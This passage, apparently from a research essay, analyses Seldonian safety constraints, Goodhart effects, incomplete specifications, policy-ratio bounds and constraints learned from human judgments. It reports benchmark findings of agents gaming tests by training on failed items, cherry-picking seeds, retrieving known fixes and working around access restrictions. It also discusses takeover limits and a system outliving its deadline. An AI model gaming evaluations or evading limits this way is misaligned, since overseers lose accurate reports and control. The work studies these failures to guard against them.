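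Agents can game a measure only when it leaves them a way to do so, as the sales example would suggest. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking on a set of competition mathematics problems, but its detector flagged most runs on BFCL, a test of how models call software functions. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 hacked most, at 1.6 and 0.8 instances per run respectively. In 22 of their 24 instances, the agent looked at which test items had failed, wrote training data to cover them and ran the test again. The GPT models hacked less, and usually did so by rerunning the same recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best score.

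A Seldonian safety test blocks both of those tricks if the designer keeps the held-out data away from the search and runs the test only once. But it doesn't block a solution that is good at avoiding flags no matter what data it is tested on.

In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), harder tasks also tended to draw cheating attempts from more models. The paper ran eight models on twenty tasks, three times each, and observed attempts on eighteen of the tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concludes that early reports of hacking by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones, which seems too strong. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by the same model on another benchmark, in which an auditor model judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. The two tests offered different opportunities to cheat, so a clean result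 on one is weak evidence about the other.

Training may contribute to gaming. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6 percent for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a variant with further reinforcement learning. It describes this comparison as suggestive and does not conclude that larger models game more. Rogero also finds the evidence on capability mixed. Two reports found more hacking in more capable models, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found less.

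None of these benchmarks tested a Seldonian algorithm, and in most cases the agents gamed an objective, not a constraint. But a coding test, like a constraint, sets a threshold to meet, and agents found ways to pass such tests without doing the work. This makes it hard to assume that a capable system would not exploit loopholes in a constraint.

### Remedies and their limits

Adding measures helps if they miss different things. Suppose the sales company adds a second judge that also catches one rival lie in ten, and counts an answer as flagged if either judge flags it. If their misses are independent, the judges together catch 19 percent of rival lies, and the ceiling on actual harm falls from 50 percent to about 26. A second judge with access to rivals' product pages might catch half of the lies, which would lower the ceiling to 9 percent. But a copy of the first judge with a new prompt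 may miss the same lies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the same idea to reward models, and the method has the same weakness wherever the models all make the same errors.

Auditing the chosen solution often takes little work. If 46 percent of the chatbot's answers are lies, a person who can recognize lies has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by reading five answers. The auditor has to read answers from the new chatbot. If the company had estimated its judge's accuracy on the old one, which told both kinds of lies equally often, it would have tightened its 5 percent limit to 2.75 percent of answers flagged. A chatbot that told only rival lies could meet that limit while lying in 27.5 percent of its answers. Beale and colleagues likewise advise regulators to inspect the strategies with the highest apparent returns, because bad strategies are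 concentrated there.

Someone also has to decide what counts as gaming. The US standards agency NIST argues that a test's validity depends on whether solutions violate the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt at gaming only if the agent's commands show its purpose. Language models read every run, people checked each finding, and eleven borderline cases went on a separate list. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids much of this judgment by planting shortcuts in 89 tasks so that software can detect their use, but this method can't measure how often agents use other shortcuts.

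An audit also loses value with use. If the company retrains the chatbot whenever an audit finds lies, and keeps the first version that passes, it is selecting for a chatbot that passes the audit, whether or not it still lies. Blocking each way of cheating once it is discovered has a similar limit. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds after developers restricted their access to GitHub, a code-sharing site where they could find answers.

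Weaker optimization keeps solutions near the region where someone has checked the measure. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. If the company allowed only chatbots whose lies were at most 80 percent rival lies, the ceiling on actual harm would be 18 percent instead of 50. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys ways to limit optimization, including penalties for moving away from the original model and indicators for stopping training early. Limiting optimization gives up some legitimate improvement, and someone still has to decide where to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on distance worked only like stopping sooner, with no better gold score at any given distance. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused Moskovitz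 and colleagues' method for comparison, it took the most conservative proxy point from several runs and needed a gold model to find it.

The user can also make the measure pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to the answers an optimizer selects, while still fitting the human comparisons. Similarly, a cost model could give higher harm scores to the answers the search favors. This addresses overconfidence about unfamiliar answers, but it can't correct errors in the human judgments.

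A simpler kind of pessimism is to lower the limit. If the company knows that its judge catches at least one in ten lies of every kind, it can keep actual harm to 5 percent by allowing flags on only 0.5 percent of answers. It then needs about 60,000 held-out answers to bring Hoeffding's margin down to 0.5 points, and more to approve a chatbot with any flags at all. It would also reject a chatbot that lied only about prices, in 1 percent of its answers, even though that is below 5 percent. The calculation also requires the judge to catch at least one in ten of every kind of lie the search could find. If nobody thought to have the judge look for some harm, it may catch none of it, and then no limit on flags can guarantee that actual harm stays within 5 percent.

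## Harms nobody thought to list

A list of constraints can leave out a harm even if every constraint on it is perfect. Suppose the sales company buys a judge that catches every lie about prices or rivals, so the measurement gap for lies is zero. The chatbot can still talk customers into subscriptions they can't afford, because none of the company's constraints covers debt.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this worry with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be possible to anticipate every such disruption. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people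 have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

But a robot that ignores the vase will often miss it by luck. The worry is serious only if optimization tends to use up whatever the list leaves out.

### Why the omitted things decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give such a reason in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each thing a person values. Utility U rises with each number. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with each number, so all the valued things draw on the same resources. Each number has a minimum. The person can name only J of the L things, where J < L, and a machine then maximizes a score that depends only on those J.

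The paper's first theorem is that if the state settles down, everything the score leaves out ends at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the state has settled and something the score leaves out is still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and raise the score by spending the freed resources on something the score counts, so the state had not settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts on a website. Its owner values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, the site starts with the values in the first row below, and the owner tells the system to maximize revenue plus engagement, leaving out diversity and well-being.

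| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, with diversity held at 7 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |

The system greatly improves the site at first, and partway through the site reaches its best possible state. An owner who judged the system on these early results would be delighted. But the system keeps going and leaves the site worse than it was at the start.

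The last row adds a constraint that diversity must not fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about objectives, but the same swap works here because the search can still reduce anything that neither the objective nor the constraint protects. Well-being again falls to zero. The constraint does some good, since utility ends above its starting value. But if revenue can't make up for a community having no well-being, the incomplete list of constraints has failed to prevent a disaster.

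A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, pushing far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of something adds less utility and takes more resources. At least one thing omitted from the objective must also be able to fall very far. Under those conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever algorithm is used. On the website the floor is zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

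Many Seldonian applications don't come close to meeting these conditions. A junk-mail filter can only move messages between two folders. In the insulin experiment, the constraint left out high blood sugar, which did rise, but the algorithm could choose only among 27 ranges, all within a range that a doctor had proposed. The theorems matter more for a system that controls a budget, or the attention of millions of people, because it has far more resources to use.

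Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. The first is for the machine to hold everything unnamed exactly where it was, so that every gain on the named things is a real gain. They admit that this is hard for a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the owner to keep revising the objective. At the start, a little extra resource raises revenue seven times as much as it raises diversity, so the owner names revenue and engagement, watches all four numbers even out at 5, and switches the system off. For this to work, the machine must waste nothing and move slowly compared with the owner's reviews. If it can be wasteful, the only safe plan in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The owner also has to see all four numbers at every review, which is hard when the problem is something she never thought of.

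### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Employers give incomplete instructions every day, and serious harm rarely follows. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats a reward function as a kind of contract and applies what economists and lawyers already know about gaps in contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten. Some gaps are oversights, while others exist because drafting another clause costs more than it seems worth or because no court could verify compliance. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

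One of the economic results they review is that when a job has a part that is easy to measure and a part that isn't, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, teaches to the test. It can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, as schools do when they pay a fixed salary. This suggests that a user who suspects her list of constraints is too short could set a lower target for the objective. If the website's owner had asked for a total of only 10 from revenue and engagement, the system would have had no reason to push diversity and well-being below 5.

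Law and custom add implied terms to contracts between people. A mover paid by the box will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention. A mover who broke it could expect to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A behavioral constraint has no implied terms. A robot whose language model was trained on a great deal of human writing may well walk around the vase too, but it would pass the safety test even if it broke the vase.

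The designer also couldn't write the implied terms down, because they vary with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe it is sacred. An incomplete contract can therefore be good enough only when something outside it deals with what it leaves out. The users of a certified algorithm need a similar safeguard, such as someone who reads their complaints.

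### Is a complete list impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let S be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the classification before reading the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The central theorem is that

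I(O; S) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

In the proof sketch, Young argues that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. A complete specification would lack nothing, which is a contradiction. But the first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Two things can be separate and still contain the same information, as a document and its photocopy can. Young labels the further claims about ambiguity as conjectures. A better argument is that people disagree about what harm is. Young gives the example of choosing between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. If people can't agree on which choice does less harm, there is no single O for a specification to capture.

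Even if the theorem is true, it doesn't rule out adequate limits. Suppose 100 actions are equally likely and ten are harmful. A cautious rule forbids 50 actions, including all ten harmful ones, while a precise rule forbids only nine of the harmful ones. Young proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. The precise rule scores 0.83 and the cautious rule only 0.23, even though only the cautious rule blocks every harmful action. The cautious rule also forbids 40 harmless actions, which may be too many, but a user who wants a limit can choose to accept that without knowing exactly where harm begins.

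Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves something firmer, about cost. A group of N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until their estimates for each of M objectives agree to within ε, with high probability. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

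For ten objectives, one person, one machine and agreement to within 1 percent, the formula gives only about 270 bits, up to a constant factor. The total becomes prohibitive when M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a plainer summary of the work, expresses optimism that small sets will be enough for many uses. A coding agent, for example, has to write working, well-documented code but doesn't have to solve morality.

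The paper has another result that is more worrying for users of large systems: if agents learn about each other's judgments by sampling, and the judgments differ only in cases that come up with probability ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. ν can be exponentially small in the number of possible states. The same arithmetic therefore applies to oversight as to rare harms. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, and advises people to concentrate on the parts where failure would be most dangerous.

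Both of these results take the M objectives as given. They measure how much more a long list requires, but don't address harms that were never listed. The person and the machine could agree perfectly about all ten objectives even if none of them concerned debt. A fairly long list is practical for a Seldonian user because, with Hoeffding's inequality, a hundred constraints that share a total tolerance of 0.05 need only about 2.5 times as much data as a single constraint does for the same margin.

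### Limiting what every disaster needs

A user who can't name every disaster may be able to restrict what any disaster would require. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), an online essay about AI takeover, makes this case. It responds to a familiar game in which one person proposes a safe goal for a powerful AI, another finds a loophole, and after a few rounds they agree that the exercise is hopeless. The essay points out that each new constraint makes the remaining loopholes harder to use. The constraints are enough if they put disaster beyond the system's abilities or make it more trouble than doing its job, even if disaster remains possible in principle.

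The essay's preferred constraints are time limits, caps on how much the system should produce, and a ban on killing people. A time limit rules out every plan that takes longer, without naming any particular catastrophe. In the discussion below the essay, titotal remarks that nobody could conquer medieval France in one second, whatever their strategy.

A commenter called Lumpyproletariat objected that constraints fail together. If a red brick wall has a 50 percent chance of being breached, building a blue one behind it doesn't cut the chance to 25 percent, because whatever got through the first wall will probably get through the second. For example, suppose ten constraints each block half of all possible disasters. If they work independently, about one disaster in a thousand gets past all ten. But if 5 percent of disasters involve something that none of the constraints' writers could have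 imagined, at least 5 percent get through, however many constraints those writers add.

This objection seems right about lists of forbidden acts, since the person writing the list can overlook the same kind of harm throughout. It has less force against limits on time or money, which every plan uses. These limits can still fail, because a system could start a program that keeps running after the system's own deadline.

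Another commenter, Mauricio, argued that severe limits produce safe systems that can't do much, since an AI that considers only the next minute won't be good at long-term planning. Titotal answered that loose limits help too, since even a hundred-year deadline removes most of what a system could gain by taking over. Chris Leong thought a few well-chosen constraints would work better than many, and expected endless debate over loopholes. Titotal welcomed the debate, since people already write laws and debug software that way.

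The essay offers most Seldonian users only modest help, because it is about preventing the end of humanity. It states that its constraints might not make an AI safe in the ordinary sense. For example, a lender can stay well within a time limit and a budget and still harm its customers. The essay also sets aside the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its builders wrote.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

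Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing a robot for any change to a room, so that nobody would have to list the vases it must not break. If the penalty measures how far the room is from its original state, the robot will try to prevent all change, including changes other people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They suggested starting instead from a policy known to be safe, if not very good, and improving on it.

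That suggestion leads to a guarantee that covers unlisted harms. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a in situation x, and let π(a|x) be the same probability for the new policy. Suppose that no action is ever more than β times as likely as it was:

π(a|x) ≤ β × π₀(a|x), for every a and x.

Now pick any harm, and let h(x, a) be the chance that action a causes it in situation x. The harm's overall rate under the new policy is the sum of π(a|x) × h(x, a) over all actions, averaged over situations. Each term in that sum is at most β times the matching term for the trusted policy, so

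rate under the new policy ≤ β × rate under the trusted policy.

With β at 20, a harm that happened 0.1 percent of the time can happen at most 2 percent of the time. Since the condition does not include h, the bound holds for every harm at once, including lies, ruinous subscriptions and harms nobody has named yet. Checking the condition requires only the two policies' probabilities, not data about harm.

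*Quantilization*, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, is an older form of the same idea. The system picks at random from, say, the best 5 percent of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best action it can find, so no action becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was in that distribution. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that loosening the limit can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once.

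Long sequences of actions weaken the bound, because the ratios multiply. If each action can be up to β times as likely, a sequence of T actions can be up to β^T times as likely. Even a ratio of 1.1 per action comes to 117 over 50 actions, which would let a harm that followed 0.1 percent of sequences follow nearly 12 percent. To keep the ratio for the whole sequence at 20, the limit on each action has to be very tight:

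| Actions in the sequence | Highest ratio per action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 |

With a thousand actions, the new policy must be almost identical to the old one at every step. A designer can instead apply the limit to the whole sequence, which lets the policy depart further at a few steps if it stays close at the others, but the total is still 20.

The bound also depends on the trusted policy's record. If a harm has never occurred in 3,000 uses, its true rate could still be about 0.1 percent, and 20 times that is 2 percent, which is too high if the harm is a death. If nobody thought of a harm, nobody may have counted it. The user then knows only that the old policy has run for years without anyone noticing something terrible, which is decent evidence about sudden, visible harms but poor evidence about slow or scattered ones. If the trusted policy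 has never met a situation, such as a new kind of customer, the user lacks even that evidence. The bound also requires h to stay the same, but taking a shortcut down a quiet street does much more harm when an app sends everyone there than when only one driver does it.

If the new system stays close to an existing policy, the user therefore no longer needs a complete list of harms, but she has to vouch for how that policy acts in the situations the new system will face. A hospital with decades of ordinary practice can often do that. Where such a policy exists and a modest improvement on it would be worth having, this counts against premise 3, the claim that writing a good enough constraint is as hard as alignment itself.

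### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues choose β from data, using a method they call conformal policy control. The user supplies a loss function that measures a listed harm, a limit α on the average loss, a trusted policy that meets the limit, and a new policy that engineers have optimized in any way they like.

1. For a given β, it caps the probability of each action at β times the trusted policy's probability, then scales the results up so that they add to 1 again.
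2. It estimates the capped policy's average loss by reweighting the trusted policy's records, as ELF does with an old classifier's. As in conformal risk control, the estimate counts the next, unseen case at the maximum possible loss.
3. It starts with a very small β, which reproduces the trusted policy, and raises β until the estimate exceeds α. It keeps the last value that passed.
4. When the system is in use, it proposes actions and rejects some of them at random, so that the ones it takes follow the capped policy.

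The average loss is then at most α plus a term that grows with how much the chosen β would shift if one record were different. The guarantee depends on the mix of situations staying stable. It is also an average over situations, so it gives little assurance about any one of them. The exact calculation is intractable, so the working version approximates the weights in step 2.

Prinster and colleagues tried the method on an artificial problem that mimics the design of biological molecules, where the harm was proposing a sequence that broke the rules. More than 80 percent of proposals soon broke the rules without control, but the method let the user set the rate. Moderate limits, which allowed more than 60 percent of proposals to break the rules, led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. In three other tasks, where a program chose which data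 to learn from, the method held violations to a target of 20 percent while the program's predictions improved.

The proof covers only the loss that the user declares, and Prinster and colleagues don't claim any protection against other harms. The cap in step 1 still provides some. If the capped probabilities add up to ψ, scaling them back up to 1 can make an action up to β/ψ times as likely as under the trusted policy. Suppose a chatbot's trusted policy gives a hard sell in 1 percent of its answers and the optimized policy does so in 60 percent. With β at 10, the cap cuts the hard sell to 10 percent. The other answers keep their 40 percent, so ψ is 0.5, and scaling up brings the hard sell to 20 percent. If one hard sell in ten leaves a customer in debt, the rate of that unlisted harm is 0.1 percent under the trusted policy, 2 percent under the capped policy and 6 percent under the optimized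 policy.

This extension is an inference that no experiment has tested, and it can fail because the search in step 3 raises β until the listed harm becomes a problem. If the listed harm is lying and the hard sell is honest, that point may never come. The search will then choose a β so high that the cap does nothing, and debts will rise to 6 percent while the certificate still holds. A user who wants protection from unlisted harms has to set her own ceiling on β/ψ beforehand and accept a less improved policy, even when the data on the listed harm would allow a better one.

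The ceiling limits good actions as much as bad ones. If doctors have been giving a treatment to one patient in a thousand, a new policy with a ceiling of 20 can give it to at most one in fifty, even if it would help half of all patients. An action the trusted policy never takes stays forbidden, however good it is. To go beyond the ceiling, somebody has to decide whether behavior with no record is acceptable.

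## Learning the constraint from human judgments

People often recognize unacceptable behavior when they see it, even if they couldn't have written a rule against it beforehand. The UMass Amherst group uses this to answer the objection that someone must write g. A user can look at logs or simulations and mark the bad episodes without knowing what caused them. The group hopes future users will define undesirable behavior in speech, in conversation or by demonstrating what they want.

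If g can be learned from human judgments, premise 3 (that writing g for serious harms is as hard as alignment itself) is much weaker, because recognizing a harm is usually easier than defining it. But a safety test needs a number for every case, so something has to turn the person's judgments into numbers. The certificate then applies to those numbers, whether or not they reflect the judgments accurately.

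### Labeling past records

In the simplest interface, the user reads records of past outcomes and marks each one as acceptable or bad. Thomas and colleagues show how to turn the marks into a constraint on changes to an existing policy θ₀. Let b(H) be 1 if the user marks outcome H as bad and 0 otherwise. Then

g(θ) = E[b(H) | θ] − E[b(H) | θ₀],

which is the expected share of bad outcomes under the new policy minus the share under the old one. The certificate says that, except with probability δ, the algorithm will not return a policy that makes outcomes this user would mark as bad more common. For insulin, H is one day's blood sugar readings, and a medical researcher would mark the days with hypoglycemia.

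Here g uses the user's judgments directly, without a model in between, so the certificate stays close to those judgments. The user doesn't have to label the new policy's outcomes, because the algorithm estimates the policy's results from the old records. But if the new policy can produce a kind of outcome that is missing from those records, nobody has labeled that kind of outcome.

The hypoglycemia example makes labeling look easier than it is, because a computer can check blood sugar against a threshold. A formula did the scoring in the insulin experiment, so the experiment didn't test human labels. Those labels are most valuable where no such rule exists, such as in judging whether a chatbot's reply is cruel, but then someone has to read every record. At thirty seconds each, 8,000 records would take about 67 hours. That is feasible for one safety test, but not for training a language model,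 which may require a judgment on every answer the model tries.

### Comparing outputs

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model to predict crowdworkers' judgments of harm. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a worker can therefore record that a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer.

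The cost model gives each answer a score C and learns to predict the comparisons through the formula

P(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂)).

If the first answer's harm score is 2 points higher than the second's, the predicted probability that workers will judge it more harmful is 88 percent. That probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons alone can't show where harm begins. Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe labels to set that point at zero. Their training pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if workers had compared each answer with an imaginary borderline one.

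The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A limit on the average can still allow some extremely harmful answers. If 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −3 and the other five have a cost of +20, the average is −1.85, which satisfies a limit of zero.

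Three rounds of training with this method cut the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Because people made that judgment, not the cost model, the drop is good evidence that a system can learn to avoid a harm nobody has written as a formula. But somebody still had to write the 14 categories of harm, and a worker who follows them may pass an answer that does another kind of harm.

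Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe answer that loses to even safer ones can end up with a cost above zero. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to an answer that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith.

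### HC-RLHF

Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the finished model meets its cost limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add one with a Seldonian algorithm called HC-RLHF. The constraint is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the answer that language model θ gives to it, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. The method has three stages.

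1. It trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harm.
2. Candidate selection trains the language model to maximize the reward under a pessimistic version of the constraint. To the average cost it adds twice the margin that the coming safety test will need, plus four times the margin for a single batch of training data. The padding offsets the overfitting that comes from checking the constraint repeatedly on the same data.
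3. In the safety test, the candidate answers held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm returns the language model only if a t-test's upper bound on the average cost is at or below τ.

Suppose the candidate answers 4,000 held-out prompts with an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. With δ at 0.1, the margin is 0.08 and the upper bound is −0.42. This is below the limit of zero, so the candidate passes.

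The guarantee follows from the general proof for Seldonian algorithms, provided that the scores from the safety test are independent, unbiased estimates of g and that their average follows a bell curve. Chittepu and colleagues show in one step that the estimates are unbiased. Each estimate is the cost model's score for one answer, less the constant τ, and g is defined as the expected value of that difference.

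The step is valid, but it doesn't check the cost model against human judgments. If someone replaced the cost model with a program that counts the words in an answer, the proof would still hold, and the certificate would guarantee answers that are short on average. HC-RLHF certifies that the average score is low. Whether a low score means little harm depends on how well the cost model learned from the comparisons and on how it scores the answers the language model gives after training. Scores from over-optimized reward models can be badly misleading.

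The limit of zero is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone. They leave out the additional training terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Adding 3 to every score would leave all the differences unchanged, so the new cost model would fit the comparisons equally well. But a language model that passed with an average cost of −1 would now have an average of 2 and fail. Someone has to look at labeled answers and decide which score is acceptable before the certificate can mean anything about harm.

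### What the experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran it 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ at 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none violated the constraint on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate is below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just under the 10 percent that δ allows. The same cost model also scored the held-out set, so the experiment supports the statistical guarantee but doesn't test the cost model. Because every candidate passed, the runs also don't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

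Another experiment tested five limits, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met the limits down to −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each limit was tested with a single run, but the results suggest that pessimistic training works as intended.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, served as an outside judge and compared answers to 100 new prompts. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF's version of LLaMA3.2-3B won 46 percent of the comparisons with Safe RLHF's version, tied 25 percent and lost 29 percent. If the two were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in fifteen. The judge was also instructed that an answer with no harm in it should aim to be more helpful, so some of the wins may reflect helpfulness. The comparisons also don't measure how many answers were harmful, because both answers in a pair could be harmful, or neither.

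Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same after release. Harmful requests that were rare in training may become common, and users may rephrase their requests to evade detection. These users look for prompts the model handles badly, so the assumption is likely to fail first where the harm is worst.

### Putting people into the safety test

HC-RLHF could certify something closer to harm if people labeled the candidate's answers in the safety test. The cost model would still guide training, where its mistakes can't break the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm finds its candidate. The constraint would become the share of answers that labelers call harmful, minus a limit such as 5 percent. With 4,000 answers and δ at 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 1.7 points, so the candidate would pass if labelers flagged no more than 132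 answers. Labeling all 4,000 at thirty seconds each would take about 33 hours.

This version catches a language model that has learned to please the cost model, because people read what it actually writes. But labelers make mistakes too. By the formula that Lee and colleagues use to correct AI judges, a certificate that labelers flag at most 5 percent of answers allows this much actual harm:

| Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Most actual harm that can pass |
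|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 80% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 6% | no chatbot can pass |

In the last row, even a perfectly harmless chatbot would draw flags on 6 percent of its answers.

Agreement between labelers gives a rough idea of their accuracy. In Dai and colleagues' project, crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53 percent of the time. If each question had one right answer and workers erred independently, each worker would be right about 79 percent of the time. A majority vote among three would be right 88 percent of the time, and among five, 93 percent. Labelers are probably more accurate than this on easy cases. Crowdworkers flagged only 2.45 percent of the final model's answers, so they can't have been wrongly flagging a fifth of the harmless ones, as 79 percent accuracy would imply.

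Voting removes only independent mistakes. If an answer contains a convincing lie about a rival's product and nobody looks it up, five labelers will miss it as easily as one. And people may disagree because they have different ideas of harm, in which case the user has to decide whose judgment counts. Suppose three people label each of 10,000 answers. All three flag 100 answers, exactly two flag 200, exactly one flags 500, and nobody flags the rest. With δ at 0.05 and a limit of 5 percent, the result depends on the rule for combining them:

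| An answer's score | Measured harm | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone flags it | 8% | 9.2% | NSF |
| Share of labelers who flag it | 4% | 5.2% | NSF |
| 1 if most labelers flag it | 3% | 4.2% | passes |
| 1 if all labelers flag it | 1% | 2.2% | passes |

The user therefore still has to write part of g, though choosing one of these rules is much easier than defining harm.

A company can reduce the amount people have to read by using an AI judge with the correction that Feng and colleagues propose, as long as the human-labeled sample comes from the new chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises against assuming that a judge is equally accurate on two models, and warns that when the models are nearly tied, even a small bias can make the worse model look better.

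### Giving demonstrations

A user who can't describe or label harm may still be able to show how to do a job properly. The algorithm has to work out what the demonstrations have in common. A driver who never crosses a certain bridge may be obeying a ban or may just live on the near side. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so an established approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for the smallest set that makes them most likely. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead trains a classifier to distinguish the situations a learner gets into from those the expert gets into, and uses the classifier as the constraint. In that case, g measures how far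 the system strays from what the expert did, whatever the expert's reasons.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) accounts for the uncertainty. Its example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The method samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. For each one, it calculates how far the robot's policy falls short of the best possible policy. It then finds a high-confidence upper bound on, say, the 95th percentile of these shortfalls. A user could subtract the largest acceptable shortfall from this bound and use the result as g. If g is above zero, the robot asks for more demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) extends such bounds to demonstrations given as images.

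The bound covers reward functions that are plausible assuming that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, according to a specific formula, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features someone has chosen. If the nurse always took care not to scare the patient but no feature reflects fear, none of the sampled reward functions will penalize scaring people.

Demonstrations can also define a safe region directly. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider drivers who have different destinations but obey the same safety rules. They describe each driver by average features and assume that every rule limits a weighted sum of those features. Suppose one safe driver spends 2 minutes an hour speeding and 6 minutes tailgating, and another spends 6 minutes speeding and 2 tailgating. Any mixture of the two must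 then be safe, including 4 minutes of each. The method allows all such mixtures and forbids everything else, even 1 minute of each, because that could break a rule the demonstrations don't exclude, such as one against obstructing traffic. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

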